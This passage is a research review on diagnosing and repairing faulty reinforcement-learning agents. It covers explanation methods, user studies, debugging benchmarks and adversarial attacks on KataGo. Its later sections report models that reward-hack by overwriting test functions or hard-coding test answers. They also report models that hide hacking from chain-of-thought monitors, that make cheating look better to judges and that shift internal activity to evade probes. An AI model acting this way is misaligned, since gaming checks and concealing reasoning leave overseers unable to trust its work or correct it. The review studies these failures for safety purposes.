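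The team collected 47 failures from Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in it, and 44 from Lunar Lander. The models received the last two states and the last action for Frozen Lake, and the last 50 steps for Lunar Lander, with eight numbers describing the lander at each step. To test whether the models were relying on memory, the team then removed Lunar Lander's name and reversed the order of the numbers. GPT-5 graded all the explanations, using one written by a person as the standard for correctness.

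The models often identified the immediate problem, such as too much speed or tilt. When the game was disguised, their explanations became more concise and followed the instructions more closely. But the explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, while DeepSeek-R1's became more correct. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had relied partly on prior knowledge of the game, and that DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the record.

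The differences were modest, and there are other possible reasons for them. Removing the game's name also removes useful information, so a model could do worse even if it hadn't ignored the record before. Even without the name, a model might still recognise the game from its numbers. GPT-5 graded its own explanations along with the others, and one of the researchers did the only human check. All three models are well behind those of late 2026. Adding the game's full documentation to the prompt lowered the average scores, mostly because the answers became longer and followed the instructions less closely.

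A bigger limitation for debugging is that the study compared explanations with the episode, not with the agent. In one of its examples, the lander is tilted by about 29 degrees at the start of the record and by 118 degrees when it crashes. "It failed to correct its tilt" describes that episode correctly but doesn't explain why the policy let the tilt grow. The models were not given the policy and could not test it on other states.

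Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tested language-model explanations against the agent's policy. They trained three agents to play Crafter, a survival game with many possible goals. One earned extra reward for progress towards diamonds, another earned it for collecting items, and the third lost reward for attacking monsters. General knowledge of the game is not enough to explain these agents' behaviour, because each was trained with different rewards.

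For each explanation, a separate language model writes five predictions. Each prediction pairs a change to the state with the action that the agent should take if the explanation is right. A program makes the change, runs the policy and checks whether the agent takes the predicted action. The faithfulness score is the share of predictions that come true, averaged over 41 questions about the agents.

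Their own method, FAX, runs similar checks before the user sees the explanation. Suppose a draft includes the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and run the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX removes or rewrites the claim.

| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
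| Plain language model | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model that uses the tools in planned steps | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Same, after reflecting on its own draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Same, after checking its claims against the agent (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.97 |

An explanation's fluency barely predicted whether it was faithful to the agent. Asking the model to reconsider its draft barely helped, so the improvement came from running the agent. Even with these checks, more than half of the predictions were wrong.

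Kim and colleagues caution that 0.46 is not the proportion of true statements in an explanation. The predictions are drawn from each explanation, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may be tested on easier predictions than one that describes a broad strategy. FAX also has an advantage because it checks its drafts by editing states, the same method the benchmark uses to grade them. The scores do not measure whether a developer who read these explanations would choose a better repair.

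## Whether explanations help people and coding agents fix faults

An explanation can be true of an agent and still not help the person who reads it. Suppose a developer watches clips of the delivery robot falling down staircases. The developer may only feel better informed. Correctly predicting that the robot will fall at the next staircase would be more useful, and working out that its camera misses the edge of the top step would be more useful still. Even then, the robot will keep falling until the developer fixes the camera. Feeling informed, predicting the agent's behavior, identifying its fault and fixing it are separate outcomes, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another.

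Developers care most about repair, but there is the least evidence that explanations help with it. People repaired an agent in the Super Mario study by Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, but nobody tried to do so without explanations for comparison. Most other user studies test only prediction or diagnosis.

### Confidence and accuracy

*ACTER* (2024) presents a method that explains a crash by finding an earlier action to change and an alternative that would have prevented the crash. In a user study, one group saw these full explanations and another saw only which action to change. Both groups then looked at crashes without explanations and tried to say how the agent could have avoided them. The first group was right 42.59% of the time and the second 42.22%, but the first group felt significantly more confident. The study compared two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show whether either is better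 than none.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive, so it learned to die quickly. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and chose which of the four goals each agent was pursuing, so random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

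| Explanation | What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | A video of what the agent did from a similar screen during training | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards | A description and graph of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | A picture of what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

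The reward forecasts helped mainly with one goal. Only the agent that learned to lose lives had forecasts that included negative rewards, and people identified its goal 50.5% of the time. They identified the other three goals about 30% of the time on average. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people most often thought that the agent that learned to lose lives had learned to eat dots.

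People also rated how easy each kind of explanation made the task and how well they understood it, but neither rating correlated with their accuracy. With the next-action descriptions, more confident answers were less accurate. A developer who chooses a debugging tool because its output seems clear could therefore choose a poor one. The most successful explanation was a video of the agent in a similar situation, but nobody in the study watched ordinary gameplay videos for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the similarity contributed.

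Recognising an agent's goal can amount to diagnosing a fault. In CoinRun, for instance, the agent's fault was heading for the end of the level instead of the coin. But choosing the right goal from a list of four is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) propose objective measures for such studies. Rachum and colleagues report that five of these are for debugging. Four measure whether people can predict the agent's next action, its goal, its sub-goals and how it would act in different circumstances. The fifth measures how long people take, but none measures whether anyone can fix the agent.

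Other comparisons also measured accuracy. Septon and colleagues (2023) tested HIGHLIGHTS and reward decomposition, separately and together, on driving and Pac-Man agents. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2024) combined reward decomposition with explanations of what would have happened if a driving agent had acted differently. The combination worked better than either explanation alone, perhaps because reward decomposition shows what the agent expects from an action, while the other explanations show what the action leads to.

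### Frogger agents with built-in weaknesses

Researchers can only check whether people have found a fault if they know what the fault is, so some build agents with known faults. Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river by jumping onto logs. The first agent was well tuned. The second could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious and often ran out of time. The third lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, twice what it earned for getting across, so it never jumped.

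The analysis covered 77 people, who watched clips of the three agents side by side and were told that the agents were human players. They answered questions such as where each player needed more practice. The researchers compared 11 ways of choosing the clips, and each person saw clips chosen in six of those ways. The score for each answer was its distance from the agents' actual performance, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the greatest possible difference.

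No method of choosing clips worked for every agent. For the overcautious agent, the distance on the practice question was only 0.03 when half the clips showed high points in its prospects and half showed low points, but 0.75 when all the clips showed rare situations. Including one clip of every kind gave poor results overall, and people were least confident with that mixture.

For the agent that avoided the river, the distance on the practice question never fell below 0.44. Sequeira and Gervasio report that viewers thought it needed practice everywhere, when its main difficulty was jumping onto logs. But their measure was unsuited to this fault because they based the right answer on where each agent died, and this agent never entered the river. It usually died when cars hit it around the grass strip before the river. A viewer who correctly named the river as the problem would have scored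 badly. A study of diagnosis has to measure where an agent needs to improve, which can differ from where it fails.

### The Space Invaders agent that could not see its ship

The clearest evidence that explanations can help people find a fault comes from *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). Olson, Khanna and colleagues trained a normal Space Invaders agent and a flawed one that could not see its own ship. The two had almost the same average score, and people could not tell them apart by watching them play.

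The method slightly changes the screen so that the agent would choose a different action. One neural network summarises the screen and learns to leave out whatever determines the agent's choice. A second network redraws the screen from this summary and the probabilities of the agent's actions. Changing the probabilities changes the parts of the screen that affect the agent's choice. The flawed agent's choices do not depend on seeing the ship, so the ship stayed in the same place in every altered screen.

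Sixty non-experts in machine learning took part, and half of them used this method. They first watched a video of each agent and said which one was malfunctioning and what it could not see. Next, they looked at ten screens with explanations for each agent and noted what the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their notes and answered the questions again.

The other half saw real game screens. For each situation, a program searched 25 million recorded steps for the most similar step in which the agent chose a different action.

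| | Redrawn screens, before | Redrawn screens, after | Real screens, before | Real screens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| Named the flaw | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

The often-quoted rise from 57% to 90% refers to picking the flawed agent out of two. The rise from 0% to 60% is stronger evidence for debugging, because a developer needs to know what is wrong. With the real screens, 17% named the flaw, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. The drop from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant.

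The redrawn screens were slightly unrealistic, but they made it easier to see what mattered to the agent. The real screens often differed from the original in many ways at once. In one example, the ship had moved, which hid the flaw. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) presents a later method that also leaves the ship in place for a similarly flawed agent.

The participants in this study knew that one agent had a malfunction, and they chose the unseen object from a list of four. A developer with a single agent and no list would have a harder task. Many participants also found the chart of their notes helpful, so a developer who looked at a few redrawn screens without keeping a tally might do worse. The study did not try to repair the agent, but the obvious next step would be to make the ship visible to it and retrain it.

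### ASQ-IT and testing hypotheses

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) tests a query tool that lets a developer who suspects a particular fault search recorded episodes for it. For a driving agent, the user chooses how a clip should start and end, such as with the car starting in the first lane and ending in the fourth, and can add a condition on what happens in between. The driving version allows 30,000 queries. In a first study, 40 people without special training learned to use it, and about 90% answered correctly on four of the six comprehension questions.

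The second study was about finding faults. Amitai and colleagues built an agent that drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen. It then switched to a different policy and tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to work out what triggered the change. Eight used ASQ-IT, and the other five watched clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS.

After practising with their tool on another faulty agent, all participants watched the same two videos of this one and suggested possible triggers. They then used their tool to check these ideas and gave a final answer. Answers scored 3 for naming only the exact trigger, 2 for including it among several suggestions, and 1 for being partly correct.

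| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First suggestions included the exact trigger | 2 | 4 |
| Average first score | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Final answer was the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |

The HIGHLIGHTS users had better first ideas, but three of them abandoned the correct trigger for a vaguer one. They complained that they couldn't find clips to test their ideas. ASQ-IT users could, for instance, request clips of the car in the second lane without another car below it and see whether it still lost control. This suggests that static clips may be enough to form a hypothesis, while queries are better for checking it. Amitai and colleagues propose using HIGHLIGHTS first and ASQ-IT afterwards.

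The numbers are too small to establish either advantage. If the tools made no difference, ASQ-IT users would give at least four of the five exact final answers by chance about 32% of the time, and HIGHLIGHTS users would have at least four of the six correct first ideas about 9% of the time. Everyone based their first ideas on the same two videos, so any real difference in those ideas must come from the earlier practice or from the people themselves.

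A set procedure can also encourage people to test their ideas. Dodge and colleagues (2021) adapted the after-action review, a structured debriefing method, to assess reinforcement learning agents. Rachum and colleagues describe the adapted review as applying Karl Popper's view that people should test a claim by trying to refute it. For example, someone who thinks the delivery robot falls only on unlit staircases should look for a fall on a lit one.

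### EvalXRL

None of these studies of clips, altered screens and queries had people repair the agent. Rachum and colleagues designed their benchmark, EvalXRL (August 2026), to measure repair directly. It replaces the human developer with a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run programs. A test works as follows:

1. The researchers plant a fault in an agent's training code or environment.
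2. The coding agent receives the code, the faulty agent and one explanation method, with documentation and tools for using it.
3. It can apply the method repeatedly, run experiments and retrain the faulty agent before submitting a repair.
4. A separate program, which the coding agent can't alter, measures how well the repaired agent performs.

The score is the share of the lost performance that the repair restores:

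repair score = (repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

Suppose the broken agent scores 20 and a healthy one scores 100. With an explanation method, the coding agent raises the score to 80, recovering 60 of the 80 missing points, for a repair score of 0.75. Without the method, it raises the score only to 60, recovering 40 of the 80 points, for a repair score of 0.5. The difference, 0.25, is the method's lift, and calculating it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the coding agent described the fault correctly.

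In the main score, values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. Rachum and colleagues will also report the unadjusted scores to show when a method does harm. For example, a repair that lowered the agent's performance from 20 to 10 would have a main score of 0 but an unadjusted score of −0.125. The researchers plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and method.

The planned faults include a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, and a cooling system trained on summer weather but used in winter. When the fault is in the reward itself, the final measurement must be separate from that reward.

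One control is a coding agent with no explanation method, which shows how much an agent can fix unaided. The other is an agent given a plain description of the fault, which Rachum and colleagues call a "cheat oracle". If the second agent still scores only 0.8, the remaining difficulty is probably in carrying out the repair.

They make three predictions:

- **Different methods will help with different faults.** Reward decomposition might help with badly balanced rewards but not with a faulty sensor. If so, a single ranking of methods would be misleading.
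- **Knowing the fault will help a lot but won't always be enough.** The coding agent may understand what is wrong and still fail to fix it.
- **Some method will make repairs of some fault worse.** This could happen if the method draws attention to a real symptom that is not the cause.

The paper contains no results. Rachum and colleagues plan to run a pilot and report it in a follow-up.

### Objections to EvalXRL

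A coding agent may not benefit from the same explanations as a person. Rachum and colleagues argue that a method that fails to help a language model is unlikely to help people, though one that does help a model may still not help people. The first claim is doubtful for methods that produce video, which people can take in quickly but a coding agent may handle badly. Rachum and colleagues suggest comparing the coding agent's results with the judgments of about 12 human programmers.

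Another objection is that a coding agent with all the source code may not need an explanation. Anyone who reads the settings might notice a discount factor of 0.3, and language models have probably seen many similar bugs in training. If the coding agent scores 0.95 unaided, no explanation can raise its score by more than 0.05. Faults such as the change from summer to winter avoid part of this problem because the code contains no mistake. Rachum and colleagues also plan to include new combinations of faults that a model is less likely to have memorised.

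The results will also depend on how well the researchers document each method. Rachum and colleagues propose testing a short and a detailed version of each method's documentation to see how much this affects the results. Planted faults may also differ from those that developers meet in practice.

Extra information does not reliably help language models fix ordinary software either. Rachum and colleagues cite one study in which access to a standard debugger improved the models' results, and another in which a full record of the program's execution helped in only two of six combinations of model and dataset.

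### AuditBench

The closest completed experiments test tools for investigating language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. One behaviour was a form of reward hacking, in which the model wrote the expected test answers into its code and presented this as a complete solution. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

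| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and plain text for the model to continue, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and having the model write the user's messages, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and writing the start of the model's replies, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

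The three best tools used another language model to write a varied set of prompts and collect the answers. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques were no better than chat.

Tools that examine or change a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess. Their usefulness depended on how the researchers had trained the model, which someone investigating a real system might not know.

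A tool can produce useful evidence without improving an investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and found several causes. The investigator never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. The honesty tool produced false leads because models often reported faults they didn't have. For the model that wrote test answers into its code, one tool detected features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

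A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, might make better use of the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. The targets were also language models with planted behaviours, so the success rates may not carry over to a robot or a game-playing agent. The same problem can still arise with those agents. For example, a saliency map could correctly highlight a staircase, and the developer might still not think to check the robot's camera.

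### Pando

A tool can also seem useful because researchers compared it with too weak an alternative. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to control for this. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. For example, a model might break a safety policy when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

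Some of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, others learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated information, and the rest had no training in explaining themselves. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and tried to predict the model's other decisions.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that examined their internal activity. When they gave false explanations or none, tools based on gradients, which estimate how much each piece of information affects the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The other tools that examined the models' internals did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that these other tools mostly detected what information was present, not what the model used to decide.

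Gradients improved prediction, but nobody used that improvement to repair a model. Zhong and colleagues also ran an automated search for better tools, but 78 experiments produced only modest improvements over gradients, even though no rule used more than four pieces of information.

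## Whether a repair removes a fault or moves it

A repair that raises an agent's score from 20 to 80 has clearly improved something, but the score still can't reveal the kinds of fault it couldn't reveal before. A CoinRun agent that ran to the end wall scored well as long as the coin was at the wall, and an agent that learned some other shortcut from a repair could score well in the same way. Most researchers who repaired agents judged the result by return or by the failures they already knew about. That may be enough for a small edit to a readable policy, but retraining can change a neural network's behaviour in any situation, so a retrained agent needs its own tests.

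### Three outcomes of a repair

Suppose the delivery robot falls down staircases because it doesn't recognise the edge of the top step. A developer retrains it on the ten staircases where it fell, and it stops falling there. The robot may now recognise edges, in which case the cause is gone. But if all ten staircases had handrails, it may have learned to stop at handrails. In that case the cause remains, and the robot will still fall off a loading dock that has no handrail. Or it may have learned to stop at any dark line on the floor, which is a new fault because it will get stuck at doorways it used to cross. Its score on the ten staircases is the same in all three cases.

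Testing the robot on variants of the failure that weren't used in the repair can show whether the cause remains. Here, those variants would include loading docks and staircases without handrails. An eleventh staircase with a handrail would be new to the robot but would not reveal the problem. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025), a study of programs that play Go and the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, separates these two kinds of test and never combines their scores. One set contains new examples of the types of position used in training, and the other contains shapes that appeared in none of the training positions, such as threats in a corner. The study also treats rotated and mirrored versions of a position as the same, so a mirrored training position isn't counted as new.

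A developer can confirm that the cause is gone by changing the diagnosed cause and nothing else. If the robot now relies on the edge, it should stop at a staircase after the developer removes the handrail, and keep moving along a flat corridor that has one. The repaired Pong agent passed a similar test, since it could play whether or not the enemy's paddle was visible.

A regression test checks for new faults by repeating tasks that the agent could do before the repair. One of the Super Mario repairs fixed most of the known failures but caused many others, so it would have failed this test. The malware agent that trained only from critical states had a milder problem. It overfit, and barely improved from ordinary starts.

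*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a patch that stops one failure without fixing its cause. A robot on a grid always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest "fear" value. Square A has a value of 0.1, and its lowest-valued neighbour is B, at 0.3. B's other neighbours have values of 0.4, so the robot returns to A and alternates between the two squares forever. A rule against undoing the last move breaks the loop. But the robot still chooses each step by fear alone, regardless of whether the step brings it closer to its goal, so it can get stuck or take long detours elsewhere. Howard proposes using a search program to evolve environments that expose such failures after the local patches are in place.

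### The attacks on KataGo

Researchers have searched for new failures after a repair most persistently in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

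The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, then ended the game by passing too. Wang and colleagues wrote a rule that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The patched program won 46% of its games against the unpatched one, so the repair weakened it only slightly.

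The repair was successful by the usual standards, but when the team trained a new adversary against the patched program, the adversary found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The adversary also won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program, even when that program examined ten million positions per move.

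The adversary also won 97.3% of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 positions, so the patch had not created this weakness. A developer who finds a new failure after a repair should check whether the old agent fails too before blaming the repair.

Both adversaries lose to human amateurs at Go. KataGo's average strength therefore did not predict how it would do against these adversaries.

### Defences and new attackers

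From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games in positions where a cyclic attack was under way. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the version from May 2023 won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary, even without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program. The adversary still used a cyclic attack, and it won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

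In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. In the first, the program trained against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against the program, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the program's training games were against the adversary and the rest were against itself. The second defence was a Go program built with a different type of neural network.

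| Defence | New attack | Positions per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Cyclic positions in training, to May 2023 | Cyclic variant | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Same, to December 2023 | Cyclic variant | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
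| Same, to May 2024 | Cyclic variant with a bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same, to May 2024 | Cyclic variant with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary of the race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic variant from a separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different type of network | Cyclic variant | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last attacker used more compute than its target because the new program had trained only briefly. Every setting in the table is at or above top human level.

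Most of the successful attacks were variants of the attack the defences were meant to stop. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, but a person can defend against all of them in the same way. The programs had learned to handle the particular rings that appeared in training, but not rings in general.

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. After the developers added examples of this attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training, the version of the cyclic attack with the bigger ring still beat it.

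The arms race also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. With the same amount of search, the version from before the race won 66% of games against the final version. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength in exchange for robustness, but a developer who looked only at results against the old adversaries would not have noticed the loss.

These repairs helped somewhat. The program from the arms race reliably beat all the adversaries it had trained against. The separate adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 positions per move to 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences made attacks harder but not impossible. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them.

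### How far understanding the weakness helped

People understood the attack well. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The defence is simply to capture the attacker's stones inside the ring before the attacker can capture the ring. This understanding let people write training positions by hand, and training on them was enough to stop the known attack.

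Nobody knew why the network misjudged rings. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, sometimes until the move before, so an explanation based on those estimates would have shown a game that was almost certainly won.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activity was similar in layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Retraining on cyclic positions changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This suggests where the network mishandles rings, but the team presented it as a lead for further research and did not base a repair on it.

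KataGo's developer suggested that the cyclic attack might work because KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches. The network might have learned a local rule for deciding whether a group of stones is safe, and that rule might fail for large groups. If so, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly should do better. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a transformer, which has that ability, until it could win two of three games against professionals. The cyclic attack still worked. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it without further training.

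Replacing the convolutions with a transformer removed the diagnosed cause, but the program was still vulnerable, which counts heavily against the diagnosis. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the study, had also suspected convolutions and conceded that this looked wrong, but added that the attack on the transformer looked clearly different. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would resist attack. They now suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake. They did not test that explanation.

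### When the explanation becomes a target

In Go, the developers used what they knew about the fault to choose new training positions. A developer can also train the agent to produce better explanations, for instance by penalising a language model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. This is riskier because the model can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the shortcut while still using it.

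Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, that a language model monitoring an agent could detect reward hacking far better when it read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. But penalising the agent for what the monitor found could leave the hacking in place and teach the agent to hide its intentions.

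Google later accidentally caused the same problem when a penalty for shortcuts also affected a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while hacking-associated features in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

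Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them in its reasoning. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end, of which it mentioned 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a small improvement, even though the number of unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Google compares it with a similar run in which the penalty did not depend on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the model in the first run stopped mentioning them because the penalty depended on its reasoning.

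Excluding the reasoning from the penalty may not fully solve the problem. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, describes training a small model on text puzzles with a penalty for using a certain word in its final answer. Such a penalty can also affect the reasoning. Reasoning that looks harmless makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. MiRL could have a more direct version of this problem because it rewards terminal agents partly for what they write after an error.

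### Rewards that depend on a monitor

Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that these results follow from the incentives. If breaking a rule earns more reward on average than keeping it, even after penalties, training can favour breaking it where the monitor won't notice. More training may then make the agent better at evading the monitor.

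A coding experiment by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, makes it possible to work out when cheating pays. Their model, Qwen3-4B, earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests. It could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. A penalty of 3 points for detected cheating left a caught cheat with 0.5 and an undetected one with 3.5. If a monitor catches 90% of cheats, cheating earns on average

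0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt earned about 1.25, because the model solved only about 35% of the problems and the monitor sometimes raised false alarms. Cheating earns more if the detection rate falls below 75%. A monitor that initially detects 90% of cheating is therefore good enough only if the model doesn't learn to evade it.

Wong and colleagues tested two kinds of monitor, a larger language model that judged the code and a probe that read the model's internal activity. Most training runs still ended in cheating when a simple penalty was based on either monitor. Simulated monitors that made random errors worked at least as well, even though they were no more accurate, because their mistakes had no pattern for the model to exploit.

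The model learned to make its cheating look better to the judge. The share of cheating responses with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with one. The share that printed labeled test cases, which made the code seem properly checked, rose from 5% to 21%. Using a different judge for the final check would not have fully solved the problem. In three of the runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges the model had never trained against.

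### Whether internal signals stay reliable

The probe reads the network's internal activity rather than its written text, but Wong and colleagues found that the model still evaded it, in two stages. The model first found ways of cheating that the probe already missed. Later, its internal activity changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. The second change is more worrying for debugging because it could also cause errors in other tools that read the network.

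The team measured how much training changed the probe's scores by giving the same responses to the original model and the trained one, then comparing the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe built from examples of this kind of cheating kept its scores when the team repeated the training runs that had supplied the examples. In new runs with the training data in a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but its scores fell by 0.32. A developer who looked only at behaviour would have called that repair a success and missed that the probe had become less reliable.

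Dropping flagged responses from training, instead of penalising them, prevented this shift. The model then got no direct signal about how to lower the probe's score. But it still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start, so the method did more to keep the probe working than to repair the model.

Other work is more encouraging. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used internal features to reward a language model for reducing and correcting hallucinations, and found them an efficient alternative to an outside judge. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that a probe could still detect toxicity after the model learned from pairs of better and worse responses, but did so less reliably after the model learned by imitating examples. Retraining the probe can help keep it useful. But toxic text is easy to recognise without a probe, so these results may not apply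 to faults that are not obvious in the output.

Wong and colleagues also improved their own monitors. In a medical task where the model learned to agree with patients' wrong diagnoses, a stronger judge, a lower alarm threshold, and easier questions reduced the fault to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. The same approach worked with a judge on a task where the model invented biographical facts. A probe did poorly on that task, catching 68% of the examples in its own training data but only about 30% of the inventions that appeared as the model learned.

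Once a monitor or a person discovers that the model in the coding task overwrites the test function, a developer can repair the fault more directly by closing that loophole and training again. Models trained without the loophole solved far more problems than those trained with it under a simple penalty. With this repair, the monitor's output doesn't affect the reward, so the model isn't rewarded for deceiving the monitor, and the developer can still use the monitor to look for the next fault.
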